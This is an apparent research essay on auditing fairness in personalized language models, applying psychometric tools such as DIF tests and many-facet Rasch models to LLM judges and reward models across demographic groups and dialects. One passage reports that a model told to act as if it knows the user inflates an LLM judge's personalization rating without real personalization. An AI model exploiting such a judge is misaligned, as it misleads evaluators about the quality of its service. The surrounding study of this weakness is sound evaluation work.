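Differences between groups on individual probes can cancel out in the overall score. Suppose group A passes each of 20 probes 70% of the time. Group B gets equally good service, but passes ten of the probes 70% of the time, five 50% of the time and five 90% of the time. Both groups score 70% overall. If the developer then shortens the test and happens to drop the five probes that are easier for B, A still scores 70% but B scores 63%, although the service hasn't changed.

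In *Psychometric Alignment*, He-Yueya, Ma and colleagues (2024) constructed an extreme case from real pupils' answers to maths questions. They created artificial pupils by shuffling each real pupil's right and wrong answers among the questions, which left the total score unchanged. The real and artificial populations had identical distributions of total scores, so comparing totals would have suggested that they were the same. But the correlation between the questions' difficulties in the two populations was only 0.07.

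DIF is easier to detect when it cancels out across probes than when most of it favors the same group. When it cancels out, the total score still reflects the level of service fairly well, so the analyst matches the right users with each other.

### The anchor problem

Matching users on their other probes works only if those probes are fair, and checking that also requires matched users. Psychometricians avoid this circularity by matching on anchor items, which they assume work the same way in all groups.

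Some such assumption is unavoidable, because passes and fails alone can't distinguish worse service from harder probes. Chen, Li and colleagues (2021), in *DIF Statistical Inference without Knowing Anchoring Items*, write the log odds of passing a probe as

aθ + d + γx

where d is the probe's easiness, x is 0 for group A and 1 for group B, and γ is the DIF effect. For two equally well-served users, e^γ is the ratio of B's odds of passing to A's. Raising B's average level of service by any constant c and subtracting a × c from the γ of every probe leaves the predictions unchanged. Knowing that even one probe has a γ of zero settles the constant.

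DIF tests therefore can't detect a bias that affects every probe alike, and neither can tests of scalar invariance. If every probe is one logit harder for B, B's users pass fewer of the other probes too, so the analyst matches them with A's users who get worse service than they do, and the matched users pass each probe about equally often. A judge that is too strict with B could cause such a bias, and psychometricians have separate methods for raters.

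Purification is a stepwise method for finding the anchors. The analyst begins by treating every probe as an anchor, tests them all, drops those flagged for DIF from the matching score and repeats with the remaining anchors. This works well if only a few probes are biased. But suppose four of ten probes are harder for B. The counts for B's users then understate how well they are served. On a fair probe they do better than A's users with the same count, so the fair probe looks biased in their favour. The analyst might then drop it and keep some of the biased ones.

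Regularized methods estimate the DIF effects of all probes at once and penalize their total size. The lasso, the best-known version, sets most effects to exactly zero and keeps those the data support most strongly. With many groups, it penalizes the effect for each combination of probe and group separately. *Measurement Non-invariance in Complex Psychometric Systems*, a 2026 dissertation from the University of Washington, proposes a penalty that considers all the effects of one probe together. In simulations, this penalty recovered small subgroup-specific effects that the ordinary lasso missed. These methods need a list of groups in advance, whereas Rasch trees search for the groups.

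Chen and colleagues point out that neither purification nor the lasso gives trustworthy p-values or confidence intervals for individual items. Their method does, without known anchors. Among solutions that fit equally well, it chooses the one with the smallest sum of absolute DIF effects. Suppose that two of ten probes with equal discrimination are one logit easier for B and the other eight are fair. The absolute effects then add up to 2. In the rival solution, B gets service that is one logit better and the eight fair probes each count as one logit harder for B. Those effects add up to 8, so the method correctly chooses the first solution.

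If six of the ten probes are easier for B, the true solution adds up to 6 and the rival to 4, so the method picks the rival. When all probes have equal discrimination, the method picks correctly if more than half of them are fair. Purification and regularized methods also rely on the assumption, stated or not, that DIF is rare. That is reasonable for an exam after years of review, but less so for an adherence test if one language model wrote all the probes and repeated the same blind spots about group B in each. An auditor would do better to choose a few anchors using outside evidence, for example by asking members of both groups to judge the responses to those probes.

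### What translation does to test questions

Many evaluations compare languages by translating one set of questions. In *Does Item Response Theory Generalize Across Languages?*, Dhar, Peng and Søgaard (2026) tested whether questions stay equally hard when translated. They gave 102 language models 250 school maths problems in 11 languages, and 103 models 400 multiple-choice knowledge questions in each of seven languages. All were open models with fewer than 20 billion parameters, much smaller than today's leading systems. The groups in this DIF analysis are the language versions of each test, and the same models answered every version.

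The researchers first fitted the one-, two- and three-parameter models separately in each language. Difficulty was the most stable property across languages. On a scale where 0 means the languages rank the questions no more similarly than chance and 1 means they rank them identically, the difficulties of the maths problems scored 0.54 in the one-parameter model. Discrimination scored 0.19 in the two-parameter model, and the guessing parameter scored 0.41 in the three-parameter model.

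The DIF test used difficulty alone. The anchors were the quarter of the questions whose difficulty rank varied least across languages, which left 187 of the 250 maths problems to test. These anchors put each language on the same scale as English, which removes any overall difference in difficulty between the languages. The test then checked whether each remaining question was still harder or easier than in English, with a correction that limits false alarms to about 5% of the flagged questions.

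| | Maths problems | Knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|
| Languages compared with English | 10 | 6 |
| Tested questions with DIF, on average | 48.3% | 31.8% |
| Range across languages | 34–63% | 21–69% |
| Average shift in difficulty | 1.14 logits | 1.50 logits |

Across both tests, a typical shift changes the chance of a correct answer by about 22 percentage points for a model whose level matches the question's difficulty. Among flagged questions, the typical change is about 38 points. Swahili had the most DIF on the knowledge questions, at 69%, and Spanish had the least, at 21%. Swahili and Telugu tied for the most on the maths problems.

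The percentages refer only to the questions tested. If all 63 maths anchors are fair, about 36% of the 250 problems have DIF in an average language. In the knowledge test, science and technology questions had the most DIF of any subject, at 45.1%, compared with 23.5% for the humanities. Science questions also kept their order of difficulty best, which is possible because questions can stay in the same order while the gaps in difficulty between them change.

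Dhar and colleagues also used the fitted models to pick the most informative half of the questions in one language, then scored language models on that half in another language. They ranked language models that had not been used to pick the questions. With the one-parameter model, this ranking correlated with the full-test ranking at about 0.95 on the maths test and at 0.88 on the knowledge test. A translated test can therefore rank language models in much the same order even when many of its questions have become harder or easier.

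The study chose its anchors from the same responses it then tested, so its results depend on stable ranks indicating fair questions. If translation into Swahili made every question harder by the same amount, the anchors would become harder too, and the models would seem weaker in Swahili. Because many open models are closely related, the standard errors may also be too small and some of the flags spurious. Still, average shifts of more than one logit are hard to dismiss as chance.

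The study gives good reason to expect large changes in difficulty when preference probes are translated. Nearly half of the school maths problems tested shifted in difficulty across languages, even though their right answers stayed the same. Translation has more room to change what is being asked in a request for gift ideas or an apology to a neighbour. But we can't infer from the study how many preference probes would shift or in which direction, because its questions have right answers and its respondents are models rather than users.

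It also can't separate a poor translation from a model's uneven knowledge of a language. Even when both translations are perfect, a model might solve a Swahili problem that is mostly numbers and fail one that depends on an unusual word. The dissertation on non-invariance had a similar problem when it treated 6,005 prompt configurations as groups and compared five open models across them. It notes that, unlike the groups in ordinary DIF studies, prompt configurations change task difficulty and model capability at the same time.

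### Applying DIF tests to preferences

As of December 2026, no published study seems to have run a DIF test on scores for following users' preferences. The review *Large Language Model Psychometrics* (2025) calls the systematic use of IRT to look for bias in language models, such as DIF across model families, "still nascent". Studies since then have mainly covered questions with right answers.

A DIF test needs people from both groups to take the same probe, but in personalized evaluations, users often have their own probes. In the hay fever test, only one user takes the picnic probe, so it can't be used to compare groups. An evaluation built for DIF testing would need preferences that occur in both groups, such as vegetarianism or a dislike of phone calls, and would use the same requests for everyone who holds them. It would leave out preferences found in only one group, though the model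 may serve those worst.

Simulated users could all take the same probes at little cost, but they may not reveal the DIF that real users would. In *Auditing Item Fairness With AI-Simulated Personas*, four language models filled in a depression questionnaire while posing as people from different demographic groups. Their answers showed DIF between genders, but the pattern differed from the one in human data.

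The audit of HarmBench is the closest existing case because it tests a behaviour, refusing harmful requests, rather than whether answers are correct. In one comparison, Stewart and colleagues compared 21 models from OpenAI with 11 from Anthropic. When they matched models on a single overall score, 13 of the 398 prompts showed DIF. When they matched models separately on direct requests, requests within a longer scenario and requests for copyrighted text, only one still showed DIF. The original flags may have arisen because the overall score combines different behaviours. For instance, whether a model reproduces a song's lyrics depends partly on whether it has memorized them.

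The same could happen in an adherence test that mixes dietary restrictions with preferences about tone. Suppose the model handles tone better for group B and dietary restrictions better for group A. Users from the two groups with equal total scores would then differ on both kinds of probe, and many probes would show DIF even though none is badly written. Matching users only on other dietary probes would remove those flags. But the DIF test would then not show that the model ignores group B's dietary restrictions more often, because that failure would lower B's matching scores too. The auditor therefore also has to compare the groups' average dietary scores. Stewart and colleagues apply the same caution to their own result, saying that it doesn't rule out real differences between developers.

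### Whether to remove a flagged probe

Some flags are false alarms. At the usual 5% significance level, testing 20 fair probes will flag one on average. *Investigating Assessment Conditions Potentially Associated with Differential Item Functioning*, a study of the Mantel–Haenszel method, concludes that when only about 5% of items are flagged, a sizeable share of the flags could be errors. Stricter thresholds would reduce these errors but miss more items that do have DIF.

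Even real DIF doesn't prove that a probe is unfair. Fairness depends on whether the difference comes from something the test is meant to measure. ETS gives the example of a licensing test for nurses in which women find a question about breast cancer easier than equally able men do. The question is fair if all nurses ought to know the answer, but it might be unfair in a test of general knowledge.

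When a probe in an adherence test behaves differently across groups, the cause will often be part of service quality. Suppose users in both groups do not eat at midday this month, group A because of a diet and group B because of Ramadan, and they ask the model to schedule a meeting with a client. The model passes this probe less often for B's users than for equally well-served users in A. Two different causes could produce the same pass rates. If the model keeps booking lunches for B's users, the failure is real and the probe should stay. But if the model moves their meetings to the evening and the scorer passes only responses that mention fasting, the scoring rule is at fault.

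Reading the flagged items may not always reveal the cause. *Are Near-Tied LLM Rankings Robust to Family-DIF-Guided Benchmark Recomposition?* (Zheng and Yang, 2026) looked for DIF between families of language models, such as Llama and Qwen, on five benchmarks. The same questions tended to show DIF in two separate sets of models. Two language models labelled the content of 250 questions with DIF and 250 similar ones without it, but no feature reliably distinguished the two groups. Human experts might have noticed something that these labels missed.

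Zheng and Yang also tested keeping only the half of the questions with the least DIF. The overall rankings hardly changed. But on four of the five benchmarks, 31–47% of pairs of models from different families that were within one percentage point of each other swapped places, compared with 11–25% for random halves of the same length and similar difficulty. On the fifth benchmark, both kinds of selection reversed about a third of the pairs. They warn that low DIF does not make the remaining questions a better measure or justify removing the others.

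An auditor who removes flagged probes should therefore report the comparison with and without them, and list the removed probes with their responses. If group B is 8 points behind on all probes and 7 points behind without the flagged ones, removing them hardly matters. If the gap falls from 8 points to 1, almost all of it comes from the flagged probes, and the conclusion depends on whether the responses marked as failures on those probes really served B's users poorly.

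## Whether LLM judges and reward models are equally strict with every group

Premise three, that the scorer is equally strict with both groups, needs its own check because DIF tests and scalar invariance tests cannot detect a judge that is too strict with group B on every probe. Psychometricians have methods for measuring strictness because human raters of writing and speaking exams differ in how strict they are. Their main tool is the many-facet Rasch model, which adds a term for each rater's strictness to the one-parameter model.

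### The many-facet Rasch model

Suppose several judges rate each response on several rubric points, giving 0, 1 or 2 marks per point. The model takes two neighbouring marks, k and k − 1, and describes the log odds of the higher one as

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k

- θ is the quality of the response.
- δ is the difficulty of the rubric point. Some points are harder to satisfy than others.
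- α is the severity of the judge. A judge with a higher α gives lower marks to the same responses.
- τ_k is the threshold for mark k, or how hard it is to move up from k − 1 to k.

If θ is 1.5, δ is 0.5 and τ_2 is 0.2, a judge with a severity of zero has log odds of 0.8 of giving 2 marks rather than 1, so it gives 2 marks 69% of the time when choosing between the two. A judge with a severity of 0.8 does so 50% of the time.

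Severity alone doesn't distort a comparison if the same judge scores both groups, because both lose marks. It does if each group has its own scorers, as when Hindi-speaking raters score the Hindi responses. A single judge can also be stricter with one group than with another. To test for this, the analyst adds an interaction term:

log(P_k / P_(k−1)) = θ − δ − α − τ_k − β

β is the judge's extra severity towards one group's material, and each combination of judge and group has its own β. If it differs from zero, the judge shows differential rater functioning. A β of 0.4 divides the odds of the higher mark by e^0.4, or 1.49. A response with an 80% chance of passing then has a 73% chance, and one with a 50% chance has a 40% chance.

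Because of the anchor problem, the analyst can't estimate β from the judge's marks alone. The usual solution is to take the quality estimates from human ratings. Adding more LLM judges can show that one judge is stricter with B than the others, but a bias against B that all the judges share will still appear as lower quality in the model's estimates.

### Nine language models rating comments about different groups

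In *Rating the Raters*, Sachdeva and Boudol (2026) applied this model to hate speech. They had nine language models, including Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.4 and Llama 3.3 70B, rate 5,990 social media comments on ten questions, such as whether a comment is insulting or calls for violence. Here θ is how hateful a comment is, and a more severe rater tends to rate the same comment as less hateful. To estimate β, they fixed each comment's hatefulness and each question's difficulty at values estimated from human ratings.

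The comments targeted 14 groups, so there were 126 combinations of model and group. In 82 of them, the model's severity towards that group differed significantly from its usual severity. Chance alone would produce about 13 such differences even at the 10% level, the loosest significance level the study marks.

All nine models rated comments about Muslims as hateful more readily than the human-based scale predicts, and most did the same for comments about Jews. They generally rated comments about gay people as hateful less readily than the scale predicts. For comments about Black people, models with higher scores on a general capability index tended to give hateful ratings less readily than predicted, while those with lower scores tended to give them more readily. Replacing one judge with another could therefore reverse a comparison between groups.

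Sachdeva and Boudol also reversed the order of the questions. This raised the severity of one model, GPT-OSS 120B, by about 0.61 logits (an odds ratio of 1.84). A comment that had an even chance of getting the higher of two neighbouring ratings would get it 35% of the time after the reversal. Reversing the order had a significant effect only for the four least capable models.

Severity also varied between questions, and 30 of the 90 combinations of model and question showed a significant difference. The models seemed to take the most serious questions more literally than people did. One comment telling an immigrant to learn the language was rated dehumanizing by 65% of people but in only 22% of the models' ratings. An adherence judge with a similar quirk on one rubric point would be harder on whichever group that point applies to most often.

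Human ratings are not a neutral standard either. *Assessing Annotator Identity Sensitivity via Item Response Theory* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022), which the study builds on, used the same collection of comments. It estimated the severity of 4,276 Black and white raters separately for comments targeting Black people and comments targeting white people. For the typical Black rater, the odds of giving a more hateful rating were 1.42 times as high when the target was Black as when the target was white. For the typical white rater, the ratio was 0.97. Sachdeva and colleagues avoid calling this bias because the comments have no agreed correct rating. Without one, the results for comments about Muslims show that the models differ from human raters as a whole, but not which is right.

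An adherence test has a better reference point, because users can say whether a response gave them what they wanted. But one group of users may rate more generously than another, so their ratings need checking too.

The size and direction of these effects may not carry over to preference following. Hate speech is about groups by definition, and developers train models to be careful with it. A judge deciding whether a packing list suits someone with hay fever may show much smaller differences. The comments were also mostly in English.

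### Why agreement between judges is not enough

Researchers usually validate judges by measuring agreement. On the question about violence, Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect, was 0.758 among the nine models and 0.697 among the human raters. But the thresholds that Sachdeva and Boudol estimated for the models' five-point ratings on this question were out of order.

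On a working scale, each threshold is higher than the last, so every rating is the most likely one at some level. Suppose instead that a three-point scale has a first threshold of 1 and a second of −1. For a comment in the middle of the scale, where the other terms add up to zero, the chances of the three ratings are 42%, 16% and 42%. The middle rating is never the most likely, so the scale works almost like a yes-or-no question. Models will still agree with each other if they all skip the middle ratings in the same way, or if they are all 0.4 logits too strict with group B.

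Correlation with human scores can also miss differences in severity. In *LLM Judges as Raters* (Sunkavalli, 2026), 12 LLM judges marked 977 Portuguese school essays from 0 to 1,000. Their correlations with the human marks were all between 0.47 and 0.56, but the strictest and most lenient judges differed in severity by 219 points. Switching to a newer version of a judge shifted the marks by up to 133 points. If an audit scored group A before such an update and group B after it, the update alone could produce a large gap between the groups. Rescoring the same 20 essays with each version detected four of the five version changes.

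Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, check whether a judge is consistent with itself by adding typos, line breaks or synonyms to its instructions. Their IRT model gives each version of the instructions its own discrimination and thresholds, but assumes that the quality of the responses stays the same. They regard a judge as unreliable if less than 70% of the variance in estimated quality reflects real differences between responses rather than estimation error. They compare a judge with human ratings only if it passes these checks.

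Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, objects that this share also depends on which responses the judge scores. If the responses are all about equally good, there is little real variance. Zhu found that a related reliability coefficient was 0.522 for a judge that got 4.7% of its verdicts wrong and 0.523 for verdicts with no errors. In simulations with the same error rate, changing how much the responses varied moved the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.68.

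Comparing a judge's reliability between groups could mislead an auditor. If group B's responses vary less in quality, the judge will look less reliable for B even if it is equally accurate for both groups. A judge can also give the same verdicts under every version of its instructions and still be stricter with B. Zhu concludes that claims about a judge require either correct labels or a design that varies the scorer. To compare strictness between groups, the auditor needs correct labels from both.

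An auditor may also miss many of the judge's errors by having people check only the responses that seem difficult to a person. *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026) fitted separate many-facet Rasch models to ratings of 1,600 news summaries by people and by 17 small open LLMs. For each summary and criterion, it measured how far the ratings fell from what the fitted model predicted. These deviations correlated at only 0.145 between people and LLMs, so the cases that were hard for people to rate were mostly not the ones that were hard for LLMs.

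### Judges that stand in for a particular user

To judge personalization, a model has to predict what a particular user would want, often from a short description. *Can LLM be a Personalized Judge?* (Dong, Hu and Collier, 2024) compared such predictions with users' own choices between two answers. GPT-4, the best judge tested, matched users' choices 73% of the time on chatbot conversations and 64% on opinion surveys. Random guessing would match 50% of the time on both.

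Newer models have replaced GPT-4, but part of the problem was missing information. Knowing that someone is a doctor does little to help predict their favourite drink. On 300 of the survey questions, human judges given the same descriptions were about as accurate as GPT-4 (63% against 62%). GPT-4's accuracy rose to 80% on questions where it rated its certainty at 80% or higher, but these were only 480 of about 3,000. If descriptions are less informative for group B, keeping only the confident judgements will discard more of B's cases, and those that remain may not represent the group.

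Judges can also mistake a familiar tone for knowledge of the user. In *APM*, Spohn, Girrbach and Akata (2026) gave Qwen3.5-27B 100 requests with no information about any user. In one condition, they told it to write as if it knew the user well. An LLM judge then rated how personalized the responses were on a nominal scale from 1 to 10, once without any description of the user and once with a persona that the responding model had never seen.

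| Instruction to the model | Overall quality | Personalization, no description | Personalization, with persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 8.06 | 1.90 | 0.81 |
| Act as if you know the user | 6.46 | 8.89 | 1.78 |
| Be warm | 7.62 | 3.92 | 1.10 |

When the judge had no persona to compare the response with, pretending to know the user raised the rating from 1.90 to 8.89, although overall quality fell. With a persona, the rating still rose, from 0.81 to 1.78. Both of those ratings are very low, and 0.81 is below the scale's stated minimum, so the judge must have given some ratings outside the scale. If a model adopts a familiar tone more often with group A, such a judge could rate it as serving A better when only its tone has changed.

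### Cancelling the judge's bias with random preferences

Spohn and colleagues designed the Arbitrary Preference Mapping benchmark to remove this kind of error. It uses simulated users whose messages show traits such as enthusiasm or anxiety. Each run randomly assigns preferences to these traits, so enthusiastic users might want persuasive answers in one run and answers that avoid persuasion in the next. A personalization method sees only the users' messages and, during training, feedback on its answers. Because the preferences are assigned randomly, the method can't succeed by relying on stereotypes about what enthusiastic people like.

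Let a be the list of a user's traits, with 1 for having a trait, −1 for having its opposite and 0 for neither. A random table C converts traits into preferences, so the user's preferences are p = Ca. The judge doesn't rate personalization as a whole. It gives each response y a score J_j(y) for each style j, such as how persuasive it is. The reward multiplies each score by the user's preference for that style and adds up the results:

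reward = Σ_j p_j J_j(y) = Σ_j Σ_i C_ji a_i J_j(y)

The entries of C average zero across runs, and C is independent of the users, the requests and the responses of an unpersonalized model. The average of each term is therefore the average of C_ji, which is zero, times the average of a_i J_j(y). An unpersonalized model's expected reward is thus zero, however biased the judge is. For example, if the judge gives every answer 9 for persuasiveness, that score adds 9 for users who want persuasion and subtracts 9 for users who want the opposite.

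In the earlier experiment, Spohn and colleagues also tried a version of this score with a midpoint of 5.5. Responses that pretended to know the user scored 5.42, and those written without instructions scored 5.52.

The proof holds within each group even if the judge treats the groups differently, so an unpersonalized model should have an expected reward of zero in both groups. But once a model has learned from feedback which users want which style, its responses depend on C, and the averages can no longer be taken separately.

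For example, suppose half the users in each group want a persuasive style and half want the opposite. The model gives all of them what they want, so it serves both groups equally well. The table shows the judge's persuasiveness scores.

| Group | Answers to users who want persuasion | Answers to users who want the opposite | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 8 | 3 | (8 − 3) / 2 = 2.5 |
| B, judge one point stricter | 7 | 2 | (7 − 2) / 2 = 2.5 |
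| B, judge sees less contrast | 7 | 4 | (7 − 4) / 2 = 1.5 |

A judge that takes the same number of points off all of B's answers still causes no gap. But a judge that is worse at telling persuasive from plain answers in group B makes the model seem to personalize less for B. This could happen if B's answers are in a language the judge handles less well. Even a constant β in the Rasch model wouldn't cancel exactly, because a shift in logits moves scores near the ends of the scale less than those in the middle.

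Random preferences therefore remove only part of the bias between groups. To check for the rest, an auditor could have the model write persuasive and plain answers for users in both groups, then compare the gap between the judge's scores for the two kinds of answer in each group. People from each group would have to confirm that the answers differ by the same amount in both.

A drawback is that the random preferences don't belong to any real group. The benchmark measures how well a method learns style preferences from simulated users, but not whether Hindi speakers get the answers they want.

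### The same response under two prompts

Reward models have an additional problem because their scores have no common zero. Most learn from pairs of responses to the same prompt, using the Bradley–Terry model. The probability that people prefer response y₁ to y₂ for prompt x is

P(y₁ preferred) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))

Adding 5 to the reward of every response to one prompt changes none of these probabilities, so training doesn't prevent such shifts. A response with a reward of 3 under one prompt therefore isn't necessarily better than one with a reward of 2 under another.

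*Aligning Language Models Towards Counterfactual Invariance* (Demir, Shen and colleagues, October 2026) tested how much this matters between demographic groups. The researchers wrote pairs of prompts that differed only in whether they described someone as Black or white, or as female or male. They used only requests where the description should make no difference to the answer, such as asking for cooking instructions. A language model wrote 16 responses to each prompt, and the reward model Skywork-Reward-V2 scored each response under both prompts. The analysis included only responses with no demographic words to swap, so the response was identical under both prompts and any difference in reward came from the prompt.

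| Comparison | Average difference in reward | Share of responses with higher reward under the first prompt | Difference for responses written for the first prompt | Difference for responses written for the second prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| White minus Black | 0.243 | 69.0% | 0.331 | 0.153 |
| Male minus female | 0.236 | 73.8% | 0.379 | 0.088 |

Demir and colleagues divide these differences into a constant advantage of about 0.24 for white and male prompts and a bonus that a response gets under the prompt it was written for. For gender, the constant advantage is the average of 0.379 and 0.088, or about 0.23, and the bonus is half their difference, or about 0.15. For race, the bonus is about 0.09.

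An auditor who averaged the rewards for each group would report the constant as a gap in service, even though the responses were identical. Scoring both groups' responses under the same prompt cancels the constant. This works only if the two users have the same preference and request and differ only in how they are described. Otherwise, a good response for one may be bad for the other.

A common form of reinforcement learning compares only responses to the same prompt, so the constant has no effect on it. The bonus does affect it, because it rewards the model for writing differently for each group. When Demir and colleagues trained a small model this way, its rewards rose, but LLM judges rated it lower on how equally it treated the groups in substance, tone and assumed ability. A bias in the scorer can therefore make the model treat people differently.

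The test covered one reward model and two demographic contrasts, with the group stated in the prompt. It couldn't reveal bias against a dialect or reduced accuracy for people with rare preferences.

### Average rewards for different groups

Real groups also differ in what they ask about, which a test with matched prompts leaves out. *Towards Large Language Models that Benefit for All* (Song, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tried to compare groups without giving them the same prompts. It treated researchers in eight disciplines as eight occupational groups and collected 2,000 scientific papers from each. Every prompt gave a paper's title and asked for an abstract, and the response was the real abstract. Eight reward models scored these prompt-response pairs.

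For each of the eight reward models, average rewards differed significantly between disciplines in at least 23 of the 28 possible pairs. Song and colleagues conclude that all eight models are unfair to some groups.

That conclusion requires the abstracts to be equally good in every discipline, as the paper's own definition of fairness states. The paper assumes this because experts wrote all the abstracts, but does not measure it. Abstracts in economics and mathematics may differ in length, clarity and how well they match their titles, and some of these differences may reasonably affect a reward model's scores. The prompts also differed, so each discipline's scores could include a different arbitrary constant. Most of the reward models ranked the disciplines similarly, but this could come from a shared bias or from real differences between the texts.

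Their main measure of unfairness is also a problem because it divides the largest gap between two groups by the average reward, which depends on where the scale's zero happens to be. If two groups average 1 and 2, the measure is 1 / 1.5, or 67%. Adding 10 to every reward changes no preference between responses but reduces the measure to 1 / 11.5, or 9%. In the published results, it ranges from −112% to 263%. Song and colleagues use this measure to argue that the reward models with the best general performance are also the fairest. By their other measure, which compares the differences between disciplines with the variation within them, the top-ranked model had the second-largest differences of the eight models.

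Demir and colleagues kept the response identical and changed only the description of the person, so they could attribute the differences to the reward model. Song and colleagues let both the prompts and the responses vary, which is closer to real use but doesn't identify the cause of the differences. An audit of real users could let each group ask its own questions and have its members judge a random sample of the responses. Comparing their verdicts with the scorer's would give the scorer's error rates for each group, which the correction by Lee and colleagues requires.

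## Dialect: when the same request or answer is worded differently

Dialect is the clearest case for testing premise three because a writer can change the wording of a text while keeping its meaning. If the score then changes, the wording must be the cause. Most of the research compares Standard American English, here called standard English, with African American English (AAE), a variety with its own grammar that many Black Americans speak. Some researchers call AAE African American Language or African American Vernacular English.

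### The paired design

African American English can leave out "is", so "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?" becomes "What my partner iPhone PIN?" An analyst collects many such pairs, has the scorer rate both versions and subtracts one score from the other for each pair. The null hypothesis is that the true average difference is zero. A paired t-test checks whether chance could explain the observed average. Studies often report Cohen's d, the average difference divided by the standard deviation of the differences. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 medium and 0.8 large.

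This design avoids the anchor problem, because the two texts in a pair should be equally good by construction. What a gap means still depends on which text the analyst translates:

- If only the request changes, the gap can come from the arbitrary constants in a reward model's scores for different prompts.
- If only the reply changes, that problem disappears, and the gap shows which wording the reward model would encourage in training.
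- If the request and two competing replies all change, the analyst can check whether the scorer still picks the better reply.

Translating a text into dialect preserves its quality only if the translation is good. Most studies translate with software that applies grammar rules, often from an atlas of English varieties called eWAVE. *DialectLLM* (Oh, Vicinanza and colleagues, 2026) showed such text to native speakers. One system's Irish English included "Thou have any tips", which Irish annotators found archaic. The guidance for another rule turned "She visited the museum yesterday" into "She has visited the museum", and models that followed it learned to drop dates. A scorer that gives such text a lower score may be penalizing poor writing or missing information rather than the dialect itself.

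The same words can also mean different things in different dialects. A shopping assistant asked for red pants should buy trousers for an American user and underwear for a British one.

*The Dialect Tax* (Yang, 2026) checked whether paired texts matched in meaning with an embedding model, which represents texts with similar meanings by similar lists of numbers. AAE tweets and their standard versions had an average similarity of 0.92, compared with 0.41 for unrelated texts. But randomly replacing about 5% of a text's characters, which can garble a name or a number, still gave a similarity of 0.956. The check therefore rules out large mismatches but not small losses of meaning.

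Another control is to add errors to the standard text. *Large Language Models Discriminate Against Speakers of German Dialects* (2025) altered each word of a standard text with 50% probability. On every trait except friendliness, the models tested were more biased against dialect than against this garbled text, so apparent typos alone don't explain that bias.

### Seventeen reward models and African American English

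In *Rejected Dialects*, Mire, Aysola and colleagues (2025) tested 17 reward models on 1,843 items from RewardBench, a benchmark in which each prompt has a preferred and a rejected reply. They removed programming questions, then used two rule-based tools to translate the prompts and replies into AAE. One tool changes the grammar and the other changes spellings to reflect pronunciation.

A reward model is accurate on an item if it gives the preferred reply the higher score. All 17 reward models were less accurate in African American English (AAE) than in standard English, by 1 to 7 percentage points and by 4 on average. The drop was statistically significant for 12 of them. For the question about the partner's PIN, one reward model scored a refusal above the reply "1234" in standard English but below it in AAE.

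This loss can create a false gap in adherence scores, as can any difference in a judge's error rates between groups. Suppose a personalized reply is truly better than a generic one for 90% of requests in both dialects, and the scorer picks the better reply 80% of the time in standard English and 76% in AAE. The personalized reply then wins 74% of comparisons in standard English but about 71% in AAE.

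The accuracy figures are based on the assumption that translation never changes which reply is better, and Mire and colleagues checked this only to a limited extent. Linguistics students who speak AAE rated the pronunciation tool 4.69 out of 5 for keeping the meaning but only 3.01 for naturalness, so some of the loss in accuracy may come from unnatural text.

The concern about odd text is greater for the study's second result. All 17 reward models gave higher scores to standard replies than to their AAE translations, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03. Mire and colleagues repeated this test on 2,365 pairs written by people, mostly tweets. On these pairs, six reward models scored standard English significantly higher, nine scored AAE higher and two showed no clear difference. One model's effect size went from 0.47 in favour of standard English to 0.65 in favour of AAE. The tweets had no prompts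 and little resemblance to chatbot replies, so the reversal may not be due to the translation software alone. But it means the machine-translated pairs can't establish that reward models generally score AAE lower.

The third test kept the prompt fixed and changed the dialect of the reply. Every reward model favoured a standard English reply, both when the prompt was in standard English (effect sizes from 0.39 to 0.96) and when it was in AAE (0.34 to 0.85). A chatbot trained with these reward models would therefore learn to answer in standard English even when the user writes in AAE. Mire and colleagues describe this as steering conversations towards standard English.

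### Opposite leanings that cancel

Yang traced dialect differences through every stage of building a language model, from splitting text into tokens to training and use. For the reward stage, ten reward models scored correct answers to reasoning problems, with each problem worded in standard English or AAE and the answer unchanged.

Eight of the ten reward models had an average gap significantly different from zero, but all ten favored standard English on some topics and AAE on others. The table shows the average gap for each topic across the ten models. The last column subtracts the overall average of 0.07, which weights each topic by its number of problems.

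| Topic | Problems | Reward gap, standard minus AAE | Gap after subtracting 0.07 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Algorithms | 313 | +0.43 | +0.36 |
| Maths | 300 | +0.04 | −0.03 |
| Logic | 362 | −0.08 | −0.15 |
| Planning | 225 | −0.14 | −0.21 |

An auditor who saw only the overall average of 0.07 might conclude that dialect hardly matters. Subtracting that average as a correction would leave most of the gap on algorithms and widen the gaps on logic and planning. The correction would also depend on the mix of topics. With only the logic and planning problems, the average would be −0.10, so the correction would have the opposite sign.

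An auditor also cannot reuse one reward model's correction for a similar model. Ai2, a research institute, built two reward models on Llama 3.1 8B. The one built on the base version favoured standard English by 0.41, while the one built on the instruction-tuned version favoured AAE by 0.19.

These gaps are small, with effect sizes of at most 0.25. Because only the prompt changed, they may also come from the arbitrary constants, so they don't show that training would make a chatbot serve AAE speakers worse.

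Yang also scored single words and word fragments as answers to a question asking for the greatest thing ever in one word. Those found only in the dialect texts, such as "wanna" and "lil", scored 0.55 higher on average than those found only in the standard texts, such as "calculate" and "regardless". The words differ in meaning, and "calculate" is a strange answer to that question, so this isn't a paired comparison. Still, the result doesn't support the idea that reward models simply penalize dialect words. An auditor therefore can't estimate the bias in a whole reply by adding up the scores of its words.

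Differences can also cancel within a topic. If a scorer rates the standard version one point higher in one pair and one point lower in the next, the average difference is zero. In *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models*, Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues (2026) therefore also average the absolute differences, which they call the counterfactual fairness gap. In this example, the gap is one point. Random variation in the scores also makes the gap positive, so an auditor needs a baseline, such as the gap between two ratings of the same text, to find out how much of the gap comes from dialect.

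### Rating two dialects side by side

Kondapally and colleagues used 2,019 AAE tweets that crowdworkers had rewritten in standard English. Three language models rated each version from 1 to 5 on 12 traits, such as intelligence, rudeness and articulation. The models rated the two versions separately, then side by side.

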